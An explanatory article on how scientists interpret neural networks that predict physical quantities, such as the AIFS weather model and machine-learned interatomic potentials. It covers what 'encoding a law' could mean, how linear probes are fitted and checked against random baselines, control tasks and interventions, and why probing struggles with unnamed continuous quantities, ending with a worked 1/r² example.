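# Explaining neural networks that predict physical quantities, and the limits of probing their hidden layers

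## Neural networks that predict physical quantities, and what explaining one means

A regression network is a neural network that outputs a real number or a field of real numbers, usually with a physical unit, such as a pressure in pascals, an energy in kilocalories per mole, or a force on an atom. Scientists use these networks to forecast the weather, simulate molecules and materials, and replace computer simulations that take too long to run. Many are accurate, but their outputs don't show how the network produced them. Researchers who try to explain these networks want to know which inputs mattered, what the network computes along the way, and whether it has learned a law of nature, perhaps one that no physicist has written down. One common method is probing, which trains a small second model to predict a known concept from the network's internal numbers. Probing requires a concept that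 someone can name, and nobody has names for many of the numbers inside a physics network.

### A weather model and a model of molecules

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable constants, its parameters. The input is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by parameters, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The results form a new list, and the next layer does the same to that. In symbols, a plain layer turns a list $h$ into

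$$h' = \sigma(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ contain the parameters and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, for instance $\max(0, x)$, which replaces every negative number with zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The numbers that a hidden layer holds for a given input are its activations. Modern designs are more elaborate than this formula, but they too pass lists of numbers from layer to layer.

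AIFS is a regression network that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run operationally since February 2025. Its inputs are the temperature, humidity, wind and height of pressure surfaces at 13 levels, plus surface quantities such as sea-level pressure and soil moisture, both now and six hours ago (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). The values lie on a grid with points about a quarter of a degree apart. From these, AIFS predicts the weather six hours ahead. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps, with each output fed back in as input, and runs in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

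In between, AIFS maps the weather data onto a coarser grid of 40,320 points and passes it through 16 layers. In the atmosphere-only version that Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) trained for *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, each point has 1,024 numbers. One hidden layer therefore has about 41 million activations for a single six-hour step, and none of them has a unit or a label.

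Nobody wrote the equations of air flow into AIFS. Its parameters come from training on past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the atmosphere that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. (So the laws of physics do get in, by way of the data.) The training program makes a prediction, compares it with what the reconstruction gives for that hour, and nudges every parameter in the direction that shrinks the error. Moldovan and colleagues did this 260,000 times in the first phase of training alone. The error is a weighted mean of squares:

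$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2,$$

with $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted value, $y_i$ the reference, and $w_i$ a weight by which the engineers decide how much each variable counts. They also rescale most variables beforehand to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the pascals and kelvins disappear on the way in and return only at the end. The formula measures the size of the miss. Whether the network got a value right for a physically sensible reason makes no difference to it.

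Chemists have their own version, the machine-learned interatomic potential, which Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) survey in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*. The network takes a list of atoms and their positions $R_i$ and predicts the energy $E$ of the whole arrangement. The force on each atom is the negative slope of the energy with respect to that atom's position, $F_i = -\partial E/\partial R_i$. A computer can use these forces to move the atoms step by step, simulating a liquid or a crystal. The network is trained on energies and forces from slow quantum-mechanical calculations, and is meant to give nearly the same numbers faster. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) reports an average energy error of 1.38 kcal/mol for its best model, UMA-M-1.1, which is close to the error of less than about 1 kcal/mol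 that chemists generally want before they trust a calculation to predict an experiment.

### What "encoding a law" could mean

People often write that a network like this has "learned the physics" or "encodes" a natural law. These phrases can refer to at least three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the network reproduces the law's predictions. Anyone who can run the network can test this without looking inside. *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?* (Lee and Dieng, 2025) does so for Coulomb's law, the rule for the force between electric charges. Two bare protons, with no electrons around them, repel each other. Their energy is proportional to $1/R$, where $R$ is the distance between them, so it is positive everywhere and grows without limit as they approach. Lee and Dieng computed this energy with five leading molecular models, including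 UMA-M-1.1. All five predicted a tightly bound pair, stable by roughly 500 kcal/mol, and gave the energy the wrong sign at practically every distance above 0.2 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). One of the five, AIMNet2, even has a Coulomb term built into its design. Two bare protons are an unusual input for a molecular model, and a chemist screening drugs will never need it, but Coulomb's law still applies to them. The average error of 1.38 kcal/mol on ordinary molecules did not reveal an error this large.

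A stronger claim is that the network computes the law's intermediate quantities, which a physicist would work out on the way to the answer. In *Beyond Scaling*, Hattori, Nakano and colleagues (2025) looked for the energies of single chemical bonds. They set up a network called Allegro to compute the total energy as a sum of numbers $\varepsilon_{ij}$, one for each atom $i$ and each of its neighbours $j$, and trained it only on total energies and forces. They added the two numbers for each bond, $D_{ij} = \varepsilon_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ji}$, and compared the result with the measured energy needed to break that kind of bond. The values agreed well. Bonds of hydrogen to carbon, nitrogen and oxygen were in the right order of strength, and single, double and triple bonds between carbon atoms had distinct values, with a spread of 0.1 to 1 electronvolt within each type (a carbon–hydrogen bond takes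 a little over 4 electronvolts to break).

The researchers chose the split into pairs, so Allegro did not come up with the idea of a bond. It did learn the values, though, and because the same total can be divided among pairs in many ways, getting the total right did not guarantee that the values would match experiment. Evidence from a network with less built-in structure is weaker. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) describes a model with no physics in its design, in which the "attention" between two atoms (a weight for how strongly one affects the processing of the other) falls as the distance between them grows. That fits Coulomb's law, but also any other interaction that fades with distance. Creed and colleagues call results of this sort preliminary.

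The most ambitious claim is that a network holds a regularity nobody has written down. Chemistry has an unusually clean case. Density functional theory, the workhorse of computational chemistry, calculates the energy of a molecule from $\rho$, the density of its electrons in space:

$$E[\rho] = E_{\text{known}}[\rho] + E_{\text{xc}}[\rho].$$

The last term, the exchange-correlation functional, collects the quantum effects that electrons have on one another. Theorists proved in the 1960s that an exact functional exists and is the same for every molecule and material. Nobody knows its formula, and according to *Derivative Informed Learning of Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (2026), the quality of the approximation used in its place is almost the only limit on the method's accuracy. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained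 a network named Skala on about 400,000 accurate energy differences to approximate $E_{\text{xc}}$. Its error on a standard set of chemical tests is 2.8 kcal/mol, lower than that of the leading "hybrid" formulas, which take more computation. Skala is still not exact, and its designers built in several properties that the exact functional must have. But its parameters also contain information about electrons that the hand-made formulas lack and that no one can state in a sentence.

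### Three questions and two words

Suppose AIFS forecasts a deep low off Ireland for Thursday, with a central pressure of 960 hectopascals. A forecaster may ask why the network predicted this value and not a more ordinary one. The answer would explain this single prediction by giving how much of the pressure drop comes from each input, such as the temperature contrast over the Atlantic or the winds aloft. An engineer may ask how the network computes pressure in general, including which activations carry which information and how the layers combine them. A meteorologist may ask whether the relation the network relies on is true of the atmosphere.

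Answering the forecaster's and the engineer's questions still leaves the meteorologist's open. If the network predicts rain partly from some accident of the training data, a complete and correct account of how it works will describe that accident. To learn about rain, the meteorologist has to study rain itself, through new observations or a theory. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) made a similar distinction between algorithmic explanations, which give the causes of a model's decision, and scientific ones. They argued that an algorithm normally can't produce an explanation without knowledge of the field.

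Researchers have used the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently for years. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) proposes a distinction that is easy to apply. Interpretability is "the ability to understand, or approximate, the inner workings of a model". It concerns only the model's structure. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value, because the formula would still show how the force depends on mass and distance. Explainability is the ability to connect what one has understood about the model with existing knowledge of the subject. The density profile of dark matter halos, the clumps of invisible matter in which galaxies sit, is interpretable but not fully explainable. Astronomers describe it with a short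 formula and know what each constant does, but they cannot explain why the curve has that particular shape. Explanation always requires at least some interpretation first, since one has to find a part of the model before relating it to anything. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretation more broadly, as translating what a machine has learned into language that people understand. This includes much of what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability.

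If explaining means connecting with existing knowledge, as in the 2026 definitions, then a truly new regularity is hard to explain at first because there is little to connect it with. This matters for a case like Skala. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a computer search for formulas that returns Newton's gravitational energy with a small extra term, $\alpha/r^3$. Anyone could read the formula, but a physicist of Newton's time could not determine from it alone whether to blame the search method, trust the model less, or conclude that Newton's theory is incomplete. General relativity does add a correction of that form. A regularity that nobody can put into a formula would be even harder to explain, which is the source of the worry about physics that works but that no human understands.

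### Quantities with a name and quantities without

Much of the research on the insides of neural networks developed around images and language, where many concepts already have names. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020) describes work that matches hidden neurons, or combinations of them, with concepts people recognise. Without having seen the network, anyone can sort photographs by whether they contain a cat, and a linguist can mark every plural noun in a text. Meteorology also has such concepts. Forecasters keep catalogues of tropical cyclones, so a researcher can check whether some activation in a weather model rises when a cyclone is present.

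If one of the 1,024 numbers at a grid point near Lisbon is 0.37, that value alone doesn't show what the number represents. It might be temperature, or a blend of humidity and wind that helps predict rainfall but that no meteorologist has had a reason to define. It might also be a familiar quantity in an unfamiliar form. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) warns that concepts in hidden layers generally "get distorted and transformed in a highly non-linear fashion". For example, a network that needs the energy of a system can work just as well with the energy's logarithm, or with the energy's cube plus a constant.

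Whether a network's internal quantities have names is a separate matter from whether its output is a number. Physicists at particle colliders use networks that sort jets, the sprays of particles from a collision, into categories. Gambhir and colleagues point out that one can test whether a hidden layer of such a network carries the jet's mass, which is a named quantity with a unit. Allegro outputs an energy, and the quantity that Hattori and colleagues found inside it is a standard one in chemistry textbooks. An image classifier outputs a word such as "cat", but it can be full of activations that nobody can describe.

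Numerical outputs and unnamed internal quantities also cause different problems. If the output is a number, the question "why this prediction?" is incomplete without a reference value, as in "why 2,500 and not 1,000 kJ/mol?" Researchers have no labels for an unnamed internal quantity, so they cannot train a probe to detect it. A physics network may have both problems, and solving one does not solve the other.

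### Who needs the explanations

Gambhir and colleagues accept that a physicist who wants a fast copy of a simulation can use an opaque network, as long as someone has checked where the copy is valid.

Before its 2025 update, the machine-learned weather model AIFS regularly forecast negative rainfall. It also forecast more convective rain, the kind that falls from rising warm air, than total rain, which is impossible because convective rain is part of the total. GraphCast, another machine-learned weather model, also forecasts negative rain. Moldovan and colleagues could see the AIFS errors on their maps and corrected them at the network's output, without needing to study a hidden layer. The function $\max(0, x)$ now sets negative rain to zero, and the network predicts convective rain as a fraction of the total, between 0 and 1.

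Errors that break no obvious rule are harder to catch. Creed and colleagues cite tests in which a molecular model predicted a system's energy to within 0.008 electronvolts but was off by 0.74 electronvolts on the energy barrier an atom must cross to move through a material. That barrier helps determine whether a material is suitable for batteries. Averaging the error over mostly stable arrangements of atoms hides this kind of failure. An explanation of what the network relies on might warn engineers before they build the battery, but only if the explanation is correct.

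Discovery is the most attractive reason to explain a model, and so far the least productive. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that a predictive model works on a problem that people have defined, with inputs and outputs that people have fixed, and does not necessarily revise its concepts. Someone still has to extract the regularity from the model. Gambhir and colleagues credit machine learning with a good deal of new physics, including insights into how dark matter halos form, but when they ask whether explaining a model has taught particle physicists anything novel, they answer "not yet". Physicists who decide what a finding means only after seeing it can persuade themselves that it is a discovery, a bug, or a reason to discard the model. Gambhir and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which findings would count as each.

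## How to probe a hidden layer and check the result

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a weather model computes the height at which the air drops below freezing, which is neither an input nor an output of the model. The simplest way to start is to probe a hidden layer for this height, which doesn't change the network. It is easy to fit a probe and get a high score, sometimes even from a network with random parameters, so most of the effort goes into checking what the score means.

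### From activations to a score

The engineer needs examples with known answers. For the freezing height, these can come from weather balloons or a reconstruction such as ERA5. The engineer runs each example through the network and stores the list of activations $h$ at the chosen layer with the known answer $f$.

If the answer is a category, the usual probe is a linear classifier,

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

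Each row of the matrix $A$ has one weight per activation and gives one category its score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the answer is a number, the probe is a linear regression,

$$\hat{f} = w^\top h + b,$$

which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A standard routine finds the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(w^\top h_j + b - f_j\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

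over the $n$ examples. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. A positive $\lambda$ penalises large weights, and statisticians call that version ridge regression.

The engineer then scores the probe on examples that played no part in the fit. For categories the score is the accuracy, the share of correct answers. For numbers it is usually

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (f_j - \hat{f}_j)^2}{\sum_j (f_j - \bar{f})^2},$$

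where $\bar{f}$ is the average answer. A perfect probe gets 1, a probe that always guesses the average gets 0, and on new examples a bad probe can fall below zero. The new examples have to be really new. The weather at noon looks a lot like the weather at six in the morning, so a random split of the maps would put near-copies on both sides. *RigidBench* (2026), a test of physics in AI video generators, avoids this trap by keeping all the data from one video on the same side of the split.

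### Why the method suits language and images

Cats and plural nouns are easy to label, and people mostly agree on the labels. Linguists have already marked number, tense and many other features in large public collections of sentences. It is also easy to collect contrasting examples, such as "walk" and "walked", which differ in little besides tense.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used such collections to probe every layer of 25 language models in six languages. Some probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and others predicted its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". At every depth, linear probes predicted inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 in English and about 0.8 to 0.9 in Turkish. Accuracy for the dictionary form started at 0.8 to 1.0 in English and declined in deeper layers. In Turkish it fell from 0.95 to 0.25.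 Inflection seems to stay easy to read at every layer, while the dictionary form becomes harder to read in deeper ones. Part of the difference may be that dictionary forms are harder to predict, because there are far more of them than inflections and many are rare.

With images, researchers often also test whether a concept affects the output. They collect pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, plus a set of random pictures, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups by their activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures. The researchers then calculate, for many other pictures, whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of these pictures for which it would. A meaningless direction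 should give a score of about 0.5.

### Measurements in place of labels

Stripes are present or absent, but every cell nucleus has a size. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, adapted the method to measured values. Their network classified small images of breast tissue as tumour or not. Pathologists judge such tissue partly by the size, shape and texture of the nuclei, so the researchers measured these properties in images with nuclei already outlined. They then fitted a least-squares regression from the activations to each measurement. Its weights form the regression concept vector $v$, which for nucleus area points towards activations typical of larger nuclei. The sensitivity of the output $y$ to the concept is the slope in that direction:

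$$S = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h} \cdot v.$$

To rank the concepts, Graziani and colleagues multiplied the regression's $R^2$ by the mean sensitivity and divided by the standard deviation of the sensitivity. A concept therefore scores close to zero if the regression fits it badly or if its effect varies widely between images. They then rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1. Contrast, a texture measure, scored 0.25, towards "tumour". Correlation, another texture measure, scored −1, towards "not tumour", the strongest effect of any concept. The regression for the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape, was unstable from run to run and had an average $R^2$ near zero, and the concept's score was also about zero.

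The procedure would be the same for a network that outputs a pressure. In the physical sciences, though, the labels have to come from a different source, because nobody can tell how much water is in a river basin's soil by looking at it. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) compared the memory cells of a river-flow network with snow and soil moisture, but its dataset had no observations of either. It used values from an older hydrological model instead, a substitute it calls "far from optimal", so a good match shows agreement with that model and only indirectly with the actual snow and soil moisture.

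In a simulation, the exact physical values are already known. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) fits a separate probe for each position and velocity in simulated systems such as a pendulum, and reports the errors in physical units.

### Decoding a half-finished forecast

The last stage of an AI weather model, the decoder, turns activations into physical units by converting the final hidden state into maps of pressure, wind and temperature. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) applies this decoder to hidden states from earlier in the network, an idea adapted from research on language models. The paper covers GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, which have 16, 48 and 32 successive processing blocks, respectively.

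Feeding an early hidden state straight into the decoder works badly. The maps show traces of the network's internal grid and some impossibly large values, because the same information sits in different combinations of activations at different depths. For each depth $i$, the researchers therefore trained a translator,

$$\tilde{X}_F = W_i \tilde{X}_i + b_i,$$

which maps the hidden state $\tilde{X}_i$ to the form that the decoder expects. The same $W_i$ and $b_i$ apply everywhere on the globe. (Aurora and ArchesWeather change resolution along the way and need up to three translators in a row.) The training data for each model were roughly 1,170 runs from the year 2020, and the target was the network's own final hidden state, so nobody had to label anything.

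Across 48 forecasts, the decoded maps improved with nearly every block in all three models, and the variables improved in a similar order. Geopotential, which gives the height of a pressure surface, was good early, while humidity improved most near the end. The early blocks of GraphCast made broad, smooth corrections of up to about 30 metres to the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, and late blocks adjusted it by about 4 metres in much finer patterns. At scales above about 1,000 kilometres, the winds were close to geostrophic balance (the balance between the pressure gradient and the effect of the Earth's rotation) almost from the start. Smaller patterns approached this balance gradually.

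Before the first block, distant places have not yet exchanged any information. Even so, maps decoded from GraphCast's hidden state at that point had, for most variables, only 30 to 70% of the error of a forecast that assumes no change. The predicted changes in geopotential had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the full forecast. Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder, which turns the weather data into activations, already makes a first forecast.

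That may be right, but the translator could be doing some of the forecasting. It was trained to produce the finished state, and its input includes the weather at two times six hours apart. Even a weighted sum can use those two times to extrapolate a moving wave. Training a translator for an encoder with random parameters would help settle this. The 48 test dates also come from the same year as the training data, but this probably matters little because there are so few adjustable constants for so many points on the map.

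Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, used the same kind of translator in a program for browsing GraphCast's activations. They selected the Sahel, found the direction in which the activations there vary most, and mapped it over the globe. The result looks much like a map of specific humidity, except at higher latitudes. They present the link to humidity as a hypothesis for further work, and a probe for humidity would be an obvious next test.

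Intermediate decoding needs no labels, but it can display only the quantities the decoder already produces. The engineer would have to derive the freezing height from the decoded temperatures. A quantity without a name would not appear on any map.

### Comparing with an untrained network

If a probe on a network with random parameters scores nearly as well as one on the trained network, the score is little evidence of what the network learned in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. A linear probe on its second layer was 96.6% accurate, compared with 96.3% on a version whose context-processing layers had never been trained.

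A linear probe can recover a quantity even from a layer with random parameters. If the layer is wide, it computes hundreds of different nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth quantity. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested how wide the layer must be. They took random points in a square, scrambled the two coordinates with 256 random cosine functions, and passed the result through a small network. With random parameters, the $R^2$ for the original coordinates was close to 1 once the layer had about 100 activations, far fewer than the 1,024 that AIFS has at every grid point.

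Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the regression backwards, to see how much of the variation in the activations the quantity explains. This reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large parameters, and 0.78 for one trained without it. The ordinary $R^2$ was 1.000 with and without the penalty. A low reverse $R^2$ is harder to interpret, for two reasons. A real weather model represents many quantities at once, so any one of them explains only a small share of the variation, and a quantity that the network stores along a curve also scores low. The researchers handle the first problem by dividing the reverse $R^2$ by the highest value it could reach in that network.

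For physics networks, it is also worth probing the raw input. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), a study of video generators, does this because the input already carries physical information. *RigidBench* shows why baselines of this sort matter. In one of its settings, probes recovered object positions almost as well from a randomised video network as from the trained ones, and training clearly helped only in the other settings.

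### Arbitrary labels

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories as the real task, so that "dog" might have label 17 wherever it occurred. The labels mean nothing, and a probe can get them right only by learning them word by word. They defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

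On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of its own was about as accurate on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Selectivity was also higher for the trained ELMo layer (31.4) than for its untrained counterpart (20.6). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still defines selectivity this way.

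Low selectivity can be misleading, though. In Li and Subramani's study, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and near zero for the dictionary form, which they attribute mostly to surface correlations. But the random labels depend on the word form, so activations that identify the word make both the real and random-label tasks easy. We would therefore expect near-zero selectivity even if the layer encoded the word's identity perfectly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the same problem. Its probe reached 74% accuracy on random labels, although its other tests had suggested that the probe learned little by itself.

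Physical measurements have no vocabulary, so the usual control is to shuffle the answers among the examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and reports

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}},$$

which is 0 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* the shuffled probes had a mean $R^2$ of −0.056, as they should if there is nothing to find.

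Shuffling all the labels shows whether a probe can fit noise, but not whether it relies on where an example comes from. A probe for sea temperature could do quite well by using only the latitude. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where success depends on the position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels only within each position. For a weather model, one could shuffle the labels across dates separately at each grid point. A probe that still scored well would be relying on the local climate rather than the day's weather.

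### Probes that do the work themselves

A more flexible probe can find information that a weighted sum misses, but it can also compute the answer itself. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) fits both a ridge regression and a small neural network, and treats a large gap in $R^2$ as a sign that the information is present in a form the regression can't read. The gap could also arise because the small network computed the answer itself. Li and Subramani found that flexible probes were on average less selective than linear ones, which suggests that some of their extra accuracy came from memorising. Hewitt and Liang reduced this problem by shrinking the flexible probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 while accuracy stayed at about 97%.

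The extreme case is to retrain the whole network on the quantity being probed. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, tried this on networks that had learned to predict a simulated supernova, though rather poorly. A linear probe on the unchanged networks did not reliably recover the gas's internal energy. After retraining, the average error was 18%, with an uncertainty just as large. Any knowledge of physics this suggests was acquired during the test. Retraining can also hide information that the original network contained. In the paper's experiments on planetary orbits, a linear probe on the unchanged network recovered the gravitational force with a correlation above 0.90, but after retraining the correlation was about 0.05.

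### Test data from a different range

Held-out examples usually come from the same conditions as the training examples, so a probe that relies on a pattern specific to those conditions will still pass. Internò and colleagues fitted their probes on simulations with physical settings in the usual range and tested them on simulations with settings outside it. For a turbulent layer of gas, the probe on the best network predicted the total internal energy with a correlation of 0.83 but an average error of 37%, so it ordered the cases well but got many of the values wrong. A linear regression on the raw inputs had a correlation of 0.32 and an error of 58%.

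This comparison favors the network. The probe on the hidden layer used the same weights at every location and summed the results, while the raw-input regression ran on the flattened maps, with a separate weight for every location. In that simulation the internal energy density is exactly 1.5 times the pressure, which is one of the inputs, so a regression on the inputs with shared weights should come close to the right answer without any network. There were also only nine test simulations. Testing outside the usual range is still a good idea, but the baseline needs the same weight sharing as the probe.

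### Why decodable does not mean used

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information can be recovered from the hidden layer, not that the network uses it. For example, a network that receives a pendulum's angle and speed can compute the next angle and speed without calculating the energy. The energy depends on the same two numbers, so a probe may find it in a hidden layer even if no later layer needs it.

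To test for use, researchers intervene. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, fitted a probe for energy and scaled its weights to a direction $u$ of length 1. They then took two pendulum states, $s$ and $s'$, and overwrote the energy reading of one with that of the other:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h(s) + u\,\big(u^\top h(s') - u^\top h(s)\big).$$

Everything perpendicular to $u$ stays the same. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researchers measure the correlation $\tau$ between the change in its output and the energy difference between the two states. A $\tau$ near 1 means the output changes with the energy difference, and a $\tau$ near 0 means it doesn't. For the pendulum, the probe's $R^2$ was 1.00, but $\tau$ was −0.01. They found much the same in Poseidon-B, a network with 158 million parameters that simulates fluids, where kinetic energy had an $R^2$ of 0.92 and a $\tau$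 of 0.06.

The paper's title refers to a further claim, that the same direction becomes important once the training objective rewards energy. In the main experiments, the evidence is a small extra output that Liao and Cao trained to compute energy, or an equivalent, from the same activations. We would expect such an output to use the energy direction, so this supports the claim less than they suggest. (They also report a $\tau$ of −1.02 in one place, which is impossible for a correlation.) The negative result is more solid, but they acknowledge that overwriting one direction may change little if the network stores energy in several and uses the others.

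Part of the trouble may lie in how people fit probes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, split the activations into uncorrelated directions and showed that the probe's weight on each one is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the quantity and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. If $\lambda$ is zero and the activations hardly vary in some direction, the denominator is tiny. A trace of accidental covariance then produces a huge weight, and the probe ends up pointing in directions that have almost no effect on the network. A positive $\lambda$ prevents this.

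They tested the idea on the language model Llama-2-7B by probing for the birth years of 8,000 people. An ordinary least-squares probe accounted for about 93% of the variance in the data used for fitting. But when they used it to replace one person's birth-year reading with another's, the model's answers were no closer to the second person's decade than without the intervention. A ridge probe accounted for only about 75% of the variance, but intervening along its direction roughly halved the distance between the model's answers and that decade. Testing on held-out data would have revealed the least-squares probe's weakness here, because its $R^2$ fell to about 0.62. In a smaller network, however, the least-squares probe was far more accurate than the ridge probe even on held-out data, yet intervening with it did practically nothing.

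Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ by the effect of the intervention instead of the accuracy of the probe. This changes how one should read older work, including the regression concept vectors of 2018, which Graziani and colleagues fitted by plain least squares. The sensitivity score in that work does involve the output, but it is the output's slope along a direction that may be mostly noise.

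The recommendation is harder to follow in physics than in a test on birth years, because it requires knowing what the output should be after the change. The right answer is obvious when someone changes a birth year from 1925 to 1985. It is much less clear what pressure a weather model should predict for Thursday if someone raises the kinetic energy reading inside it and leaves every other activation direction alone.

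A test of a probe has to measure the network's own output. Li and Subramani shifted activations from past tense towards the "-ing" form and reported that inflection is highly steerable, but they judged success with their own probe. Their result shows that the shift changes the probe's reading, but not whether it changes what the language model writes.

Probes can also miss a quantity that a network uses, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the network ignores it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count in them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

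Whether a network uses what it stores can greatly affect its accuracy in new conditions. Liao and Cao trained twelve networks on a task with a misleading shortcut, and a probe found the relevant quantity in all twelve with an $R^2$ of 1.00. Interventions showed that only some of the networks used the quantity. When the shortcut stopped working, those networks had an accuracy of 1.00 and the others 0.14. The task was artificial, with a deliberately added shortcut, and nobody has yet shown such a clean split in a working weather or chemistry model.

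## Why probing falters when a quantity has no agreed name or form

The argument against probing physics networks rests on five premises. A probe can find only what somebody has thought to label. A network can store a physical quantity in many equivalent forms, and the probe may test for the wrong one. The laws of physics tie quantities to each other, so several different targets fit the same activations. A continuous quantity, unlike a grammatical property such as plurality, has no natural point at which it counts as present. Finally, scientists disagree about what the coherent parts of a dynamical system, such as a turbulent fluid, are. If all five premises hold, probes should work for categories such as cats and nouns and fail for quantities such as pressure and wind. Each premise is at least partly true, but some weaken the case for probing much less than others, and some also apply to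 cats and nouns.

### Looking only for what has a label

Almost by definition, a probe needs labels for the quantity it looks for. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) list this requirement among the limitations of their own probes for gravitational force. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel conclude that nobody can make a discovery by comparing a hidden layer with a list of known candidates.

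Having to define a quantity before probing for it limits discovery much more than verification, and physicists can have many quantities to verify. A simulation can easily supply a hundred derived quantities for every example, while a linguist has to pay people to label sentences. The quantities don't have to be ones the network was trained on. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) reports that probes can recover such properties from the unchanged activations of two atomic models, ORB-v3 and UMA-S. Its main scores come from boosted decision trees, which are flexible enough that they may compute part of a property themselves rather than read it from the activations. The paper therefore also fits linear probes and, for comparison, trains a small network from scratch on the same labels.

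A list of probed quantities doesn't show what is missing from it. Probes for a hundred quantities may all succeed while the 1,024 activations at each grid point of a weather model also carry another quantity that isn't on the list. The reverse $R^2$ gives a rough idea of how much remains unexplained, but probing can't show whether the remainder is an unnamed physical quantity or junk.

### A neuron that stores 1/r²

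Imagine a network that predicts the motion of two bodies with fixed masses. One of its neurons has the activation $h = 1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between the bodies, and a researcher fits a linear probe for $r$. Let $r$ take all values between 1 and $b$ with equal probability. With a single activation, the probe's $R^2$ is the squared correlation:

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,h)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

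The averages needed are simple integrals:

$$E[r] = \frac{b+1}{2}, \quad E[h] = \frac{1}{b}, \quad E[rh] = E\!\left[\frac1r\right] = \frac{\ln b}{b-1}, \quad E[h^2] = \frac{b^2+b+1}{3b^3}.$$

They give

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{(b-1)^2}{12}, \quad \mathrm{Var}(h) = \frac{(b-1)^2}{3b^3}, \quad \mathrm{Cov}(r,h) = \frac{\ln b}{b-1} - \frac{b+1}{2b}.$$

For $b = 1.2$, $r$ and $1/r^2$ have variances of 0.003333 and 0.007716 and a covariance of −0.005059, so $R^2$ is about 0.995. For $b = 10$, the variances are 6.75 and 0.027 and the covariance is −0.2942, so $R^2$ is about 0.47. The fit is worse over the wider range because the curve $1/r^2$ is almost straight between 1 and 1.2 but bends sharply between 1 and 10.

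The neuron is the same in both cases, and its value $h$ gives the exact distance, $r = 1/\sqrt{h}$, on either range. Only the researcher's choice of examples has changed, so the scores of 0.995 and 0.47 are not evidence for or against the network storing distance as such.

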